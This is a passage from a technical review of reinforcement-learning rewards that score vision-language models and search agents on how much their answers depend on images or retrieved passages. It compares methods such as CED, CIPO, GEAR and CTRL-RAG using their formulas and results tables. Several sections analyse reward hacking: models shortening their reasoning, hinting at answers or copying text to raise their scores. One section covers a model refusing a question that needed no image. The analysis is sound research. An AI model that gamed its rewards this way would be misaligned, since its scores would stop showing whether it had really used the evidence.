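But 63.4 per cent is not very high. In more than a third of the counting questions, the supposed evidence mattered no more than random regions did. The model may not have used the evidence, the box may have been wrong, or the measurement may have been too noisy. CED doesn't distinguish between these cases, and a correct answer may lose most of its reward in any of them.

It is unclear how precisely the box must be placed. On 41 counting questions, the average margin fell from 0.501 for boxes that overlapped the original by at least 70 per cent to 0.219 for those that overlapped it by less than 30 per cent. But in the same test, the margin was 0.386 for the original box and 0.532 for a box shifted by a fifth of the image's shorter side, which suggests that 41 questions are too few to settle this.

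A high margin also doesn't mean that the evidence supports the answer. One training question asks how many colors on a fruit sticker are not blue, and the paper shows three responses that all answer 2. The response with the highest reward, 0.92, listed three colors as its evidence (orange, white and black). Its answer may well have depended on the sticker, but it didn't follow from the colors the model listed.

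These checks all measure the signal, not its effect on training. A training run with random object boxes would have shown how much of the benefit comes from masking the right place, but *Evidence-RL* doesn't report one.

### The comparison on Qwen3.5-9B

The main controlled experiment compared four ways of training Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on the same 15,314 questions for 2,000 steps. One run used only the correctness reward, another used PAPO, and a third used VPPO, which adjusts the training signal according to how much the response depends on the image. The table gives the model's scores before and after this training.

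| Benchmark | Before training | Correctness only | VPPO | PAPO | CED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 80.80 | 89.90 | 86.87 | 86.87 | 93.90 |
| SpatialEval | 52.73 | 40.45 | 38.32 | 8.59 | 54.35 |
| HallusionBench | 47.20 | 57.93 | 58.37 | 58.46 | 78.10 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 46.44 | 72.90 | 72.97 | 69.96 | 73.10 |
| FREAK | 9.95 | 18.73 | 19.07 | 19.40 | 23.12 |
| MathVista | 80.00 | 73.40 | 72.50 | 14.00 | 83.75 |
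| MMBench | 88.03 | 79.44 | 79.62 | 44.87 | 88.58 |
| MMMU | 66.21 | 36.00 | 37.33 | 33.22 | 75.67 |
| ScienceQA | 90.78 | 82.24 | 81.09 | 34.24 | 93.61 |
| Average | 62.46 | 61.22 | 60.68 | 41.07 | 73.80 |

CED beat correctness-only training by 12.58 points on average, but nearly 60 per cent of this gap arose because correctness-only training lowered the model's scores on five of the nine benchmarks. On MMMU, a set of university-level exam questions, the score fell from 66.21 to 36.00. If the correctness-only model had kept its original scores on those five benchmarks, it would have averaged 68.6, and CED would have led by about 5 points.

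If CED prevents such damage, that is a real advantage, but the cause of the damage is unclear. Training capped each response at 64 tokens, which may have taught the correctness-only model to answer exam questions without working through them. But CED had the same cap and improved on MMMU, so the cap can be only part of the explanation.

The newer model's starting scores are also strangely low. Before training, it scored 47.20 on HallusionBench and 80.80 on CountBench, while Qwen3-VL-8B, an older and slightly smaller model, scored 72.86 and 94.90. The newer model may have lost points because it formatted its answers badly or ran out of tokens, and almost any training on short answers could fix that. CED raised the older model's average by only 1.33 points. It raised the averages of Qwen2.5-VL's 3B and 7B versions by 4.59 and 5.94 points, but the paper gives no benchmark scores for a correctness-only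 run of any of these three models.

PAPO's score of 41.07 came from a failed run. The model repeated itself in a quarter of its responses and reached the 24,000-token limit in 58 per cent of them. This resembles the collapse that Wang and colleagues had prevented with entropy terms, so the score is strong evidence against PAPO only if the retraining included those terms. In another comparison in the same paper, which did not hold the training data fixed, a PAPO model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 63.80, above the original model's 61.19 but below CED's 67.13.

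### Shorter reasoning and refusals

*Evidence-RL* compared two places to apply the margin. The version in the table scores only the final answer, while the alternative averages the margin over every token of the written reasoning. The alternative earned a higher average reward in training (0.259, compared with −0.009), but largely by shortening its reasoning, which fell to 3.6 tokens on counting questions, compared with 49.3 for the answer-only version. When asked how many beds were in an image, it wrote only "The beds" and then answered 2.

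A model can easily raise its average margin without reading the image any better, by leaving out words that don't depend on the image. Suppose a chain has 50 tokens, of which three name objects and have a margin of 0.8 each, while the other 47 are connecting words with a margin of zero. The average is 0.048, and deleting the connecting words raises it to 0.8.

The benchmark average barely reflected the problem, at 73.06 for the version with shortened chains and 73.80 for the other. Scores on MMMU fell from 75.67 to 68.23, but scores on FREAK, which tests details that contradict expectations, rose from 23.12 to 30.35.

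Scoring only the final answer removes the incentive to cut the reasoning, but it may miss evidence that the reasoning already states. The printed formula leaves out the written reasoning, so it is unclear whether that reasoning is still in the model's input when CED scores the answer. If it is, reasoning that already contains "two beds" could keep the answer probable after the beds are removed from the image, just as reasoning can preserve a fact from a deleted document.

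Another side effect appeared on ScienceQA items with a blank image. One asks for the mass of a cement truck and offers 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces. The original model chose 20 tons, but the CED-trained model replied that it could not determine the answer from the image, and the benchmark marked it wrong. The paper describes the refusal as the intended behavior because the image contains no evidence. This is hard to accept for a question that needs no image, although a refusal would be right if the question were about a missing X-ray.

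Training presumably did not remove the model's knowledge of how much a cement truck weighs, since its average on eight text-only benchmarks fell by just 0.27 percentage points. The model seems to have learned not to answer from memory when an image is present but useless. How it learned this is unclear, because the reward does not directly lower the probability of an answer under a mask. Perhaps a preference for answers that needed the image carried over to cases where the image did not help.

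### Can a reward computed from text do the same?

The paper argues that no reward computed from text alone could solve the problem, however capable the judge. Let Q be the question, Y the answer and S the reward, and let G be 1 if the model took the answer from the evidence and 0 if it took a shortcut. If S depends only on Q and Y, two responses with the same question and answer get the same reward. Once Q and Y are known, S therefore reveals nothing about G:

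I(S; G | Y, Q) = 0

where I here stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. It follows that training on such rewards cannot distinguish a model that reads the image from one that guesses, if both give the same answers to the same images.

This is true almost by definition for a single answer, but it has less force as a claim about training. Besides the question and the model's answer, an ordinary correctness reward uses a reference answer, which normally depends on the image. If the training set includes a car with three wheels, a model that assumes four earns nothing for that image. Correctness rewards therefore separate models that read the image from models that guess, unless guessing also gives the right answer on every training image.

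Another remedy is to choose images on which guessing fails. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 687 pairs of images, in which a small edit changes the correct answer to the same question. Among the pairs where each model got at least one image right, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the same answer to both images in 53.0 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 5.8 per cent. A reward for getting both images right would penalise repeating an answer without testing the model's probabilities. But each edit needs a verified new answer, whereas CED needs only a box.

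The argument is stronger against a judge that reads the model's reasoning but cannot see the image. Such a judge could prefer the response that mentions a spare wheel over the one that assumes a normal car. But it couldn't check that the spare wheel exists, so it would reward invented details just as much.

The formal version in the paper's appendix has a flaw. It defines a training signal as closed to the evidence if the signal can be calculated from the training history, the image, the question, the answer and the reward. CED's margin is calculated from the image, the question, the answer and the current model. If the history includes the model's parameters, CED is closed by this definition too, apart from its random choice of controls. The appendix also claims to show that CED adds information about grounding, but the proof assumes this.

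### How much the boxes prescribe

CED doesn't prescribe how the model reaches its answer internally, but it does specify where the evidence should be. *Evidence-RL* calls its boxes weak proposals because people drew them around objects in general, without any particular question in mind. But the procedure takes the box from the record attached to each question, which may name a target object, and uses the center of the image only as a last resort. Some training questions also include coordinates, such as one that asks how many poles within a given area of a ski slope are not black.

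This guidance can penalise sound answers. A model that identifies an object from its reflection may depend very little on the object's own box. A question about the position of two objects has evidence in two places. CED's controls need only avoid the chosen box, so one of them may cover the other object and lower the margin of a model that is reading the image properly. If the correct answer is that no remote control is in the picture, there is no object to mask. Some *VisualFLIP* puzzles change a mirror's angle or a sorting rule while the objects stay the same, so a box around an object could easily miss the relevant evidence.

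Other methods constrain the model's internals more directly. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses annotated evidence regions as a target for the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) first masks annotated regions to find the tokens whose predictions change, then rewards correct responses that attend more to the image at those tokens. Both methods need annotations and also partly prescribe how the model should process the evidence, which CED does not.

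Doing without annotations has its own drawbacks. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana, 2026) rewards attention to any part of the image that isn't white background. Adding this to rewards for format and accuracy changed one model's accuracy on physics problems from 8.5 to 9.7 per cent and another's from 18.3 to 17.1 per cent, both within the variation between runs. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) lets the model cite parts of a page, and a judge that also sees the correct answer rates whether they are relevant and sufficient. This rewards good citations, but a model could remember the answer and then cite the right paragraph.

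### The same contrast as a reward and as a loss

*VISEXMEM* (Roy, Leiter and Eger, 2026) applies a similar contrast to a model that checks captions. The model splits a caption into claims, such as "yellow fire hydrant", and decides whether the image supports each one. The evidence region, E, comes from existing annotations or an object detector. The control region, R, must match E to within 15 per cent in area and 20 per cent in aspect ratio, and barely overlap any evidence region in the image. The overlap rule fixes the weakness in CED's controls when a question involves two objects.

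Evidence-RL first used the contrast as a reward. A correct "yes" earned 1 plus a bonus of up to 0.3, depending on how much more the evidence region mattered than the control. A wrong verdict earned −1. But the bonus depends on the image and the claim, not the sampled response, so every correct response in a group gets the same bonus, and GRPO's normalization removes it. If six of eight responses are correct, their advantages are 0.58 and those of the wrong responses are −1.73, whether the bonus is 0.3 or zero. The bonus can affect the advantages only when some responses are malformed, because these earn a third value, −1.25.

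CED is meant to avoid this by scoring each response separately. On counting tasks, 90 per cent of groups contained responses with the same final answer but different rewards. But if CED scores only the final answer and does not take the reasoning into account, identical answers should have identical drops for any given region. The differences in reward could then come from the random choice of controls.

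For their final model, Roy and colleagues instead added the contrast to the training objective as a loss. Let s be the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and let D(E) and D(R) be the falls in s when the model loses sight of E or R. The loss, before an overall weight, is

softplus(0.25 − [D(E) − D(R)]) + 0.5 softplus(0.25 − D(E)) + softplus(0.75 − [s(only E) − s(only R)]) + 0.25 softplus(s(I) − s(only E) − 1)

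where softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), a smooth penalty that fades once a target is met. The terms with D require the evidence region to matter, and to matter more than the control. The other terms test whether the region is enough by itself, by hiding the rest of the image. CED has no such test, which could help when other parts of the picture would also support the answer.

This loss directly teaches the model to say "no" when the region is hidden. That is usually the right answer for a caption checker, since an image with the hydrant blurred out no longer supports a claim about a yellow hydrant. The loss would be riskier for a model that answers general questions, because it would encourage the model to withhold things it knows.

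The table gives averages over the five benchmarks in the comparison, for models with 4 and 9 billion parameters.

| Training | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 65.0 | 70.4 |
| Further training with the region bonus | 65.7 | 70.5 |
| Reward for correct verdicts, with the contrast as a loss | 68.3 | 73.4 |

The bonus had a small effect, as expected from the arithmetic. The advantage of the loss is less certain, because the runs also differed in how much earlier training material they repeated. The run with the loss repeated examples of every earlier task, as well as pairs of true and altered claims, while the reward runs repeated only examples of splitting captions. When Roy and colleagues removed all such repetition from the 9B model's last two stages, its final average fell from 73.4 to 68.2, below both reward runs. No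 run in the comparison removed only the loss, so its separate effect is unknown.

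## Hiding retrieved passages from a search agent: CIPO

The image methods supply all the evidence before the model starts to write, whereas a search agent collects evidence as it works. The agent writes a thought and a search query, a retriever adds the passages it finds to the text, and the agent reads them before writing its next thought and query. This continues until the agent answers or runs out of turns. An agent that relies on memory can follow the same steps by guessing the answer, searching for that guess, and repeating the guess once a retrieved passage supports it.

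Even very large agents often fail to use what they retrieve. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the queries of agents with at least 230 billion parameters on difficult web-research questions. More than half of the queries started from the agent's own ideas rather than from anything it had retrieved. When the agents did find a passage that supported the answer, they used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

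*Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CIPO, a training method that rewards an agent when its next step depends on what it has just retrieved. CIPO needs neither annotated evidence nor a second model to grade the reasoning.

### Scoring the next step twice

Let h be the question and everything else in the agent's text up to its latest query, E the passages that this query returned, and a the thought and query that the agent writes next, which together have m tokens. CIPO computes the probability of a once in the normal way and once with the passages hidden, written M(E). The difference per token is the Evidence-Access Log-Likelihood Ratio:

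EALR = (1/m) [log π(a | h, E) − log π(a | h, M(E))]

This is the sensitivity S averaged over tokens, with the agent's own next step in place of an answer. (*IG-Search* (2026) instead scores the known correct answer, with real and with random documents.)

Suppose a search agent is asked when the company that built a certain bridge went bankrupt. The first search returns a passage that names the builder, and the agent's next query contains that name. The agent would have been unlikely to write that name if the passage had been hidden, so EALR is high. If the agent had already guessed the builder from memory, it would have written the same query either way, and EALR would be close to zero. A negative score means the step was more probable without the passages.

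To hide the passages, CIPO stops the tokens of a from attending to them in every layer of the network. The passages stay in the input, so no word changes position. However, tokens between the passages and the thought, such as the marker that opens the agent's turn, may still pass some of the passages' information to it unless the program treats those tokens as part of E.

Before the division by m, the average score is a KL divergence. The agent wrote a with the passages visible, so the average weights each possible step by its probability under that condition:

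Σ π(a | h, E) log [π(a | h, E) / π(a | h, M(E))] = D(π(· | h, E) ‖ π(· | h, M(E)))

where the sum runs over every step the agent could write. PAPO maximises a divergence of this kind directly. CIPO computes both probabilities with a frozen copy of the agent and treats the score as a fixed reward, so its updates, like CED's, do not directly lower the masked probability.

Dividing by m breaks the identity because steps differ in length. Suppose an agent that can see the passages writes either a five-token step or a 50-token step, each with probability 0.5, and hiding the passages changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. Without the division, the scores are −0.59 and 1.61, and their average is the KL divergence, 0.51. Dividing by m gives −0.118 and 0.032, and their average, −0.043, cannot be a KL divergence because it is negative.

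The division prevents an agent from raising its score just by writing more. But it also favors leaving out words that don't depend on the passages. That is how the reasoning shrank when *Evidence-RL* averaged its margin over every token. Guo and colleagues don't report the length of their agents' thoughts, so it is unclear whether those shrank too.

### Adding the outcome reward

For each question, CIPO generates 16 trajectories (complete runs of the search loop) of at most five turns each. It standardises the EALR scores across all the trajectories, and separately standardises the outcome rewards, so that neither dominates because of its scale. The advantage of turn t in a trajectory with T turns is the sum

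A(t) = z(t) + z(t+1) + … + z(T)

where z(T) is the standardised outcome reward and the earlier terms are standardised EALR scores. The general formula discounts later terms, but the experiments set the discount factor to 1. Every token that the agent wrote in a turn receives that turn's advantage.

Early turns can therefore receive a positive advantage in a trajectory that ends with a wrong answer. If the three standardised EALR scores are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5 and the outcome is −0.9, the first turn has an advantage of 1.4. Training then makes the agent's first thought and query more probable, even though they led to a mistake.

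The printed formulas also assign credit oddly. The score with index 1 measures how much the second thought and query depend on the first search results, but the sum includes this score only in the advantage of turn 1. If the code follows the formulas, training reinforces the query that found the influential passages but gives the second thought no credit for relying on them.

### Correctness as a filter

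Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets and tested them on seven. They measured accuracy by F1, which reflects how many words the answer shares with the reference answer. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, decided whether each trajectory depended on evidence that supported the reference answer (supportive use) and whether it relied on evidence that didn't help (irrelevant use). The results for the 7B model were:

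| Reward | Supportive use (%) | Irrelevant use (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 21.9 | 11.3 | 0.372 |
| EALR only | 48.5 | 28.9 | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7 | 9.1 | 0.504 |

Training with EALR alone produced 2.2 times as much supportive use and 2.6 times as much irrelevant use as outcome-only training. This is expected, because the formula rewards an agent for reacting to a passage whether or not the passage is useful. Adding the outcome reward to EALR raised supportive use further and cut irrelevant use by more than two-thirds. The 3B model showed the same pattern.

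So the reward for correct answers seems to be much of the reason the agent favors relevant passages. A step that follows an irrelevant passage may earn as much EALR as one that follows a relevant passage, but it is less likely to lead to the right answer. Agents trained on the outcome reward alone used supportive evidence only about twice as often as irrelevant evidence, compared with nearly seven times as often for agents trained on both rewards. Perhaps EALR gets the agent to react to passages often enough for the outcome reward to reinforce the reactions that lead to correct answers.

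The gains in F1 are less certain, because the outcome-only baseline is weak. Its scores on all seven datasets are identical to those the paper lists elsewhere for Search-R1, an earlier search agent trained on outcomes. Guo and colleagues also trained the 7B model with GRPO, presumably on the outcome reward alone, and it scored 0.429, almost the same as EALR alone. They report that CIPO improved the 3B model's F1 by 12.00 per cent over GRPO, which implies a GRPO score of about 0.407, compared with 0.393 for EALR alone.

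With GRPO as the baseline, EALR alone therefore doesn't improve accuracy. The combination adds 0.075 for the 7B model and 0.049 for the 3B model, well below the 0.132 and 0.120 in the ablation. The improvement is still substantial, and the 7B model gained on all seven datasets. The extra scoring made each training step only 5 to 9 per cent longer.

### Changing what the mask covers

In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained the 3B model separately with each of four masks. The first hid a random span of the context as large as the retrieved block, the second hid only the supportive evidence, and the third hid only the non-supportive evidence. The fourth, which ordinary CIPO uses, hid the whole retrieved block. All four runs kept the outcome reward.

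| Hidden text | Supportive use (%) | Irrelevant use (%) | Selectivity | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random span | 35.0 | 34.5 | 2.1 | 0.382 |
| Supportive evidence only | 62.5 | 14.2 | 60.2 | 0.448 |
| Non-supportive evidence only | 28.4 | 45.3 | −20.5 | 0.345 |
| Whole retrieved block | 55.2 | 10.6 | 66.7 | 0.456 |

The random-span run shows that CIPO's benefit depends on which text is hidden. It serves a similar purpose to the matched image regions in *Evidence-RL*, but it is a separate training run, and CIPO's reward never subtracts the effect of hiding other text.

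These results also show that rewarding correct answers does not reliably filter out the use of irrelevant text. The 3B model trained only on outcomes had an irrelevant-use rate of 12.4 per cent. The rate was nearly three times as high with the random mask and higher still with the non-supportive mask, although both runs rewarded correct answers. A sensitivity reward aimed at the wrong text can evidently outweigh the outcome reward.

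Hiding the whole block works about as well as hiding only the supportive evidence, which requires annotations. A possible explanation, which Guo and colleagues don't test, is that the block includes the supportive passages when a search succeeds, and when a search fails, the agent often should react to the unhelpful results. For example, if they describe another bridge with the same name, a sensible agent adds the town to its next query. CIPO can reward this reaction, whereas a mask restricted to supportive evidence has nothing to hide.

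The CIPO paper concludes that CIPO is more selective than the version with annotations, but it gives no formula for selectivity. The conclusion holds if selectivity is the ratio of supportive to irrelevant use (5.2 for CIPO and 4.4 for the version with annotations), but not if it is the difference between them (44.6 points for CIPO and 48.3 for the version with annotations).

When Guo and colleagues scored everything the 3B agent wrote after a search, instead of only its next thought and query, average F1 fell from 0.456 to 0.342. They think scoring the longer text mixes the effect of one set of passages with the effects of later searches and reasoning.

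### Finding evidence and using it

The supportive-use rate counts all trajectories, including those in which the agent never found a supportive passage. An agent that gets better at searching will therefore score higher even if it gets no better at using what it finds. This is a real possibility for CIPO, because its formulas, as printed, give the credit to the query.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separately examined how well a search agent finds evidence and how well it uses that evidence. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 14,000 questions with annotated supporting passages. One version received only an outcome reward, while another also got credit for each search that retrieved new supporting evidence. Adding this credit raised average F1 from 51.25 to 54.34 per cent. The second version retrieved more of the evidence, but when the two agents had found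 similar amounts, their answers were about equally good. Huang and colleagues conclude that training mainly improved the search. Their reward credited retrieval directly, so the result need not hold for CIPO, but the same analysis would show how much of CIPO's gain comes from better searching.

The judge, GPT-5.5, is another weak point. The paper doesn't report a human check of its verdicts, although people did check the evidence passages that another model had extracted. The judge also sorted trajectories into evidence-driven and prior-driven, and it classed 41.9 per cent of CIPO's as evidence-driven, compared with 29.9 per cent of IGPO's. IGPO, the method in Wang et al.'s *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, rewards progress towards the known answer. But the written criteria for the two categories overlap, because a trajectory that uses passages to "verify" an answer counts as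 evidence-driven, while one in which passages only confirm an existing hypothesis counts as prior-driven. The judge also reads the agent's thoughts, so an agent that quotes its passages may look evidence-driven even if it had settled on the answer beforehand.

Changing the evidence and watching what the agent does would avoid the need for the judge. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) did this with agents that take actions through software tools. Withholding one decisive record in each of 43 tasks lowered the share of runs in which the agents acted. The drop was 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in about half the runs. On 22 of the tasks, altering a record so that it ruled out the action lowered the share by 55 to 70 points. Guo and colleagues report no such test for CIPO, although the replaced facts in *Search-G1* would have been suitable for one.

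Even such a test would show only that the agent depends on retrieved text, which may be wrong. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, added eight paraphrased copies of a false claim to a search corpus and left the correct source in place. Agents then switched to the false answer on 58 to 73 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. The three agents whose search results were recorded adopted the false answer in 25 to 34 per cent of cases when they had retrieved the correct source, and in 70 to 85 per cent when they had not.

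An agent misled in this way depends heavily on its evidence and would presumably earn a high EALR. The outcome reward would penalise it only if the training corpus contained such false copies. Outcome rewards also discourage an agent from admitting that it lacks evidence, because a wrong guess is penalised no more than a refusal. When Yang and colleagues removed the correct source, an untrained 7B model declined to answer 47 per cent of the questions. After outcome-only training, the rate was between 3 and 14 per cent.

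*LiveBrowseComp* found signs of excessive sensitivity in much larger agents. When it removed every document that supported the answers, agents got an average of 6.2 per cent of questions right in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1 per cent when they had no search tool. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes the drop to dependence on internal knowledge, but agents that ignored their search results would have kept the answers they remembered. Some may have withheld an answer they couldn't confirm, and others probably followed irrelevant documents to a wrong one. Rewarding these agents for more sensitivity could make them more likely to follow irrelevant documents. CIPO's effect on agents of this size is unknown, since its experiments used only the two small models.

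### Copying from the passages

EALR may also reward an agent for quoting, though this is an inference from the formula and Guo and colleagues did not observe it. The mask hides the passages but leaves the earlier words of the same thought visible. Once the agent has copied a fact into its thought, the words that reason from that fact are about equally probable with and without the passage, so they add little to the score.

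Suppose one thought copies a sentence of 12 tokens from the passage, each with a probability of 0.9 when the passage is visible and 0.2 when it is hidden. Its EALR is 1.50. Another thought takes only a date from the passage, a single token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.05, and then reasons for 19 tokens that the mask doesn't affect. This second thought may be more useful, but its EALR is 0.14, less than a tenth of the first thought's.

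Copying can do harm when a model reads long documents. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven models arithmetic problems buried in irrelevant text and measured the share of three-token sequences in their reasoning that came straight from the prompt. With 8,000 tokens of context, the share ranged from 20.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. It rose with context length in every model, reaching 70.8 per cent for Qwen-3.5-Plus at 64,000 tokens.

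For one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Fang and colleagues then compared accuracy with the share of ten-token sequences in its reasoning that were copied from the prompt. When this share was below 40 per cent, the model solved 55 to 64 per cent of the problems. Above that, accuracy fell to 11 per cent and then to zero, while the reasoning grew from about 21,000 tokens to more than 58,000. The drop remained when they compared problems with the same number of steps, so difficulty doesn't explain it. But the model may also copy more because it has failed to find the numbers it needs. Moderate copying did no visible harm. On ten-step problems, accuracy was 62.5 per cent when less than a fifth of the reasoning was copied and 68.8 per cent when between a fifth and two-fifths was.

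Correct solutions also copied more selectively. In DeepSeek-V3.2 and five of the six other models, they had a higher ratio of overlap with the key evidence to overlap with irrelevant text. Fang and colleagues turned this into a reward called GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward):

R = correctness + 0.1 × overlap with key evidence − 0.3 × overlap with irrelevant text

Correctness is 0 or 1, and each overlap is the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also appear in that part of the prompt. Their average scores for Qwen3.5-9B on long-document benchmarks were:

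| Reward | Contexts up to 32,000 tokens | Contexts up to 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Correctness and key-evidence overlap | 73.4 | 61.9 |
| Correctness and irrelevant-text penalty | 72.0 | not reported |
| All three terms (GEAR) | 81.3 | 74.8 |

Rewarding overlap with the key evidence made the model worse unless the penalty was also applied. Two larger models showed the same pattern but lost only about 2 points. This resembles the rise in irrelevant use under EALR alone, but here the model was also rewarded for correct answers throughout, and that didn't prevent the damage. Filtering by correctness worked much better in CIPO, perhaps because its agents read a few short passages at a time rather than a document of many thousands of tokens.

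The formula for the overlap reward seems to encourage a model to repeat the key evidence over and over, because overlap is measured as a share of the reasoning and copying irrelevant text dilutes it. Fang and colleagues instead think the reward encourages a model to copy everything, since this includes the key evidence. When they added it for a 35-billion-parameter model, the model's reasoning on one benchmark grew from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens, while the copied share barely changed, from 35.7 to 36.6 per cent. With the full reward, the reasoning fell to 2,066 tokens and the copied share to 27.0 per cent. The full reward contains the same incentive to repeat the evidence, so it is unclear why the penalty was enough to counter it.

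GEAR requires someone to mark the key evidence in advance, or a program to build questions around chosen passages. It also compares wording without removing or changing anything, so a model can get the full overlap reward by copying the right sentence and then answering from memory, but gets little if it paraphrases the evidence. EALR can also reward a model that copies the evidence and then answers from memory, because it scores the thought that contains the copied sentence and not the final answer.

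## Scoring a known answer with and without documents: CTRL-RAG and ECA

A reward based on a difference in likelihood depends on which text is scored and what context the model is given during scoring. CIPO's EALR scores the agent's own next step, so the agent controls the scored text. Scoring a known correct answer removes that control because the answer's words are fixed in advance, but the agent can still influence the score if the context includes its own thoughts.

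Rewarding the likelihood of a model's own text works badly when nothing is subtracted from it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a bonus for responses that were probable given the request. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but rated quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and much of the text was repetition, which is easy to predict. Subtracting the text's likelihood when the evidence is removed should help, because text that is equally predictable with and without the evidence then earns nothing.

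### CTRL-RAG: removing one supporting document

Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, use such a subtraction to train a model that answers from a set of documents, D. Annotations mark some of the documents as supporting the answer, and the rest are noise. CTRL-RAG scores the response y that the model itself wrote, not a known answer. It removes each supporting document d in turn and keeps the largest drop:

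C(y) = log π(y | q, D) − min log π(y | q, D without d)

The noise documents and any other supporting documents stay in place. For a response of T tokens, the reward is C/√T if C is above 1, and zero otherwise. Tan and colleagues chose this threshold because over 95 per cent of responses scoring below 1 contained nothing recognisable from the supporting documents.

Dividing by √T is a compromise. With no division, the model soon wrote long, repetitive responses that ran to the token limit. Dividing by T kept response length static and slowed learning. With √T, the length rose and then settled, although longer quotations still score higher. For example, if each quoted token has a probability of 0.9 with the document and 0.2 without it, a 12-token quotation scores 5.2 and a 48-token quotation scores 10.4.

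Repeated citations score lower than first mentions. Tan and colleagues attribute this to dividing by √T, but that divides every token's score by the same number. More likely, the first mention makes the second predictable even without the document, as with EALR.

Removing one document at a time also brings back the problem of the two arsonists. If two documents both give the date, removing either one changes little, so a response that relies on them may get no reward. The training questions came from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require facts from several documents, so this may have been rare.

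A response with a high contrast can still be wrong, since the model may have followed a document that is wrong. The final version therefore rescales the contrast within each group of responses, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, and multiplies it by a correctness score of 0 or 1. As a result, if all eight responses to a question are correct and rely heavily on the documents, the one with the lowest contrast still gets 0, the same as a wrong answer.

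Tan and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, and tested each with and without written reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Reward | 8B, reasoning | 8B, no reasoning | 30B, reasoning | 30B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 81.6 | 72.0 | 80.3 | 77.6 |
| Correctness | 83.6 | 77.0 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| Correctness and citations | 83.9 | 79.0 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
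| Contrast | 83.8 | 79.7 | 85.0 | 82.3 |
| Contrast × correctness | 85.0 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 83.1 |

The contrast alone, which never checks the answer, beat the correctness reward in all four settings, but it had the advantage of using the document annotations. The reward for correctness and citations also used them, and the combined reward beat that reward by only 0.7 to 1.9 points. The gains were also uneven. For the 8B model without reasoning, about 70 per cent of the combined reward's lead over the correctness reward came from one set of biomedical questions.

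PRGB is a benchmark that uses placeholders to keep models from answering from memory. The paper claims a lead of over 3 points in every comparison on it, but in its own results the contrast's leads over the correctness reward were 1.4, 0, 3.6 and 2.0 points.

In ablations on the 30B model without reasoning, the details made little difference. Using the average drop instead of the largest changed the average score from 81.8 to 81.7, and adding the threshold gained about half a point in both versions. Multiplying by correctness was slightly better than adding it with the largest drop (83.1 against 82.9), but worse with the average drop (82.4 against 83.0).

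Training with this reward probably did not make the model forget what it knew, which is a worry with rewards of this kind. Its accuracy with no documents stayed about the same during training and ended at 27.9 per cent, compared with 29.1 for Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size. Its responses did become steadily less probable when the critical document was removed, but that may simply be because they included more material from the documents. However, the reward compares contexts that still contain noise documents, so a model could learn to withhold answers only when it sees those.

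Strengthening the reference penalty prevented collapse with PAPO, but the penalty had the opposite effect with CTRL-RAG. Training collapsed within 20 steps at all four penalty weights that Tan and colleagues tried, and they dropped the penalty. They argue that it resists the changes the contrast rewards. But the penalty resists the changes that any reward encourages, so this hardly explains why the model produced garbled text.

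### Raising the score with a hint

Several methods for search agents score a known answer. *A²TGPO* (2026), like IGPO, credits each turn with the change in the probability of the correct answer. *TIPS* (Xie et al., 2026) uses a similar score and reports that it raised a 7B model's exact-match accuracy by 11.8 per cent relative to PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm. These methods score the answer given the whole dialogue so far, including the agent's thoughts.

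Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* that an agent can raise such a score by hinting at the answer, even when its search has failed. Suppose the bridge opened in 1932, and the model gives that year a probability of 0.02. A search finds nothing useful, but the agent writes that the bridge must date from the 1930s and lists all ten years. If the probability of 1932 rises to 0.1, the score goes up by 1.61 without any new evidence.

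Hints raise the score here because they appear only in the later context. If both contexts contain the same words from the agent, hinting no longer helps. Suppose the evidence would raise the answer's probability from 0.05 to 0.9, a gain of 2.89. If a hint has already raised the starting probability to 0.6, the gain is only 0.41, so hinting lowers the agent's score.

*IG-Search* falls in between. Its agent summarises the documents after each search, and the score compares the real documents and summary with documents and summaries from other questions. A summary containing a lucky guess would therefore raise the score, but the credit goes to the search query's tokens, so training doesn't directly reinforce the guess.

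When the aim is to reward reasoning, the model's own words are meant to affect the score. *GeneralThinker* (2026) scores the known answer after the model's reasoning, because good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. The same score would be a poor measure of whether a search found anything.

### ECA: scoring from the documents alone

Wang, Wang and colleagues call their alternative Evidence-Based Credit Assignment (ECA). It gives the model a separate prompt that contains only the question and the documents found so far, without duplicates and in a fixed order. The score is the average log probability per token of the known answer a*, which has L tokens:

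Φ(D) = (1/L) log π(a* | q, D)

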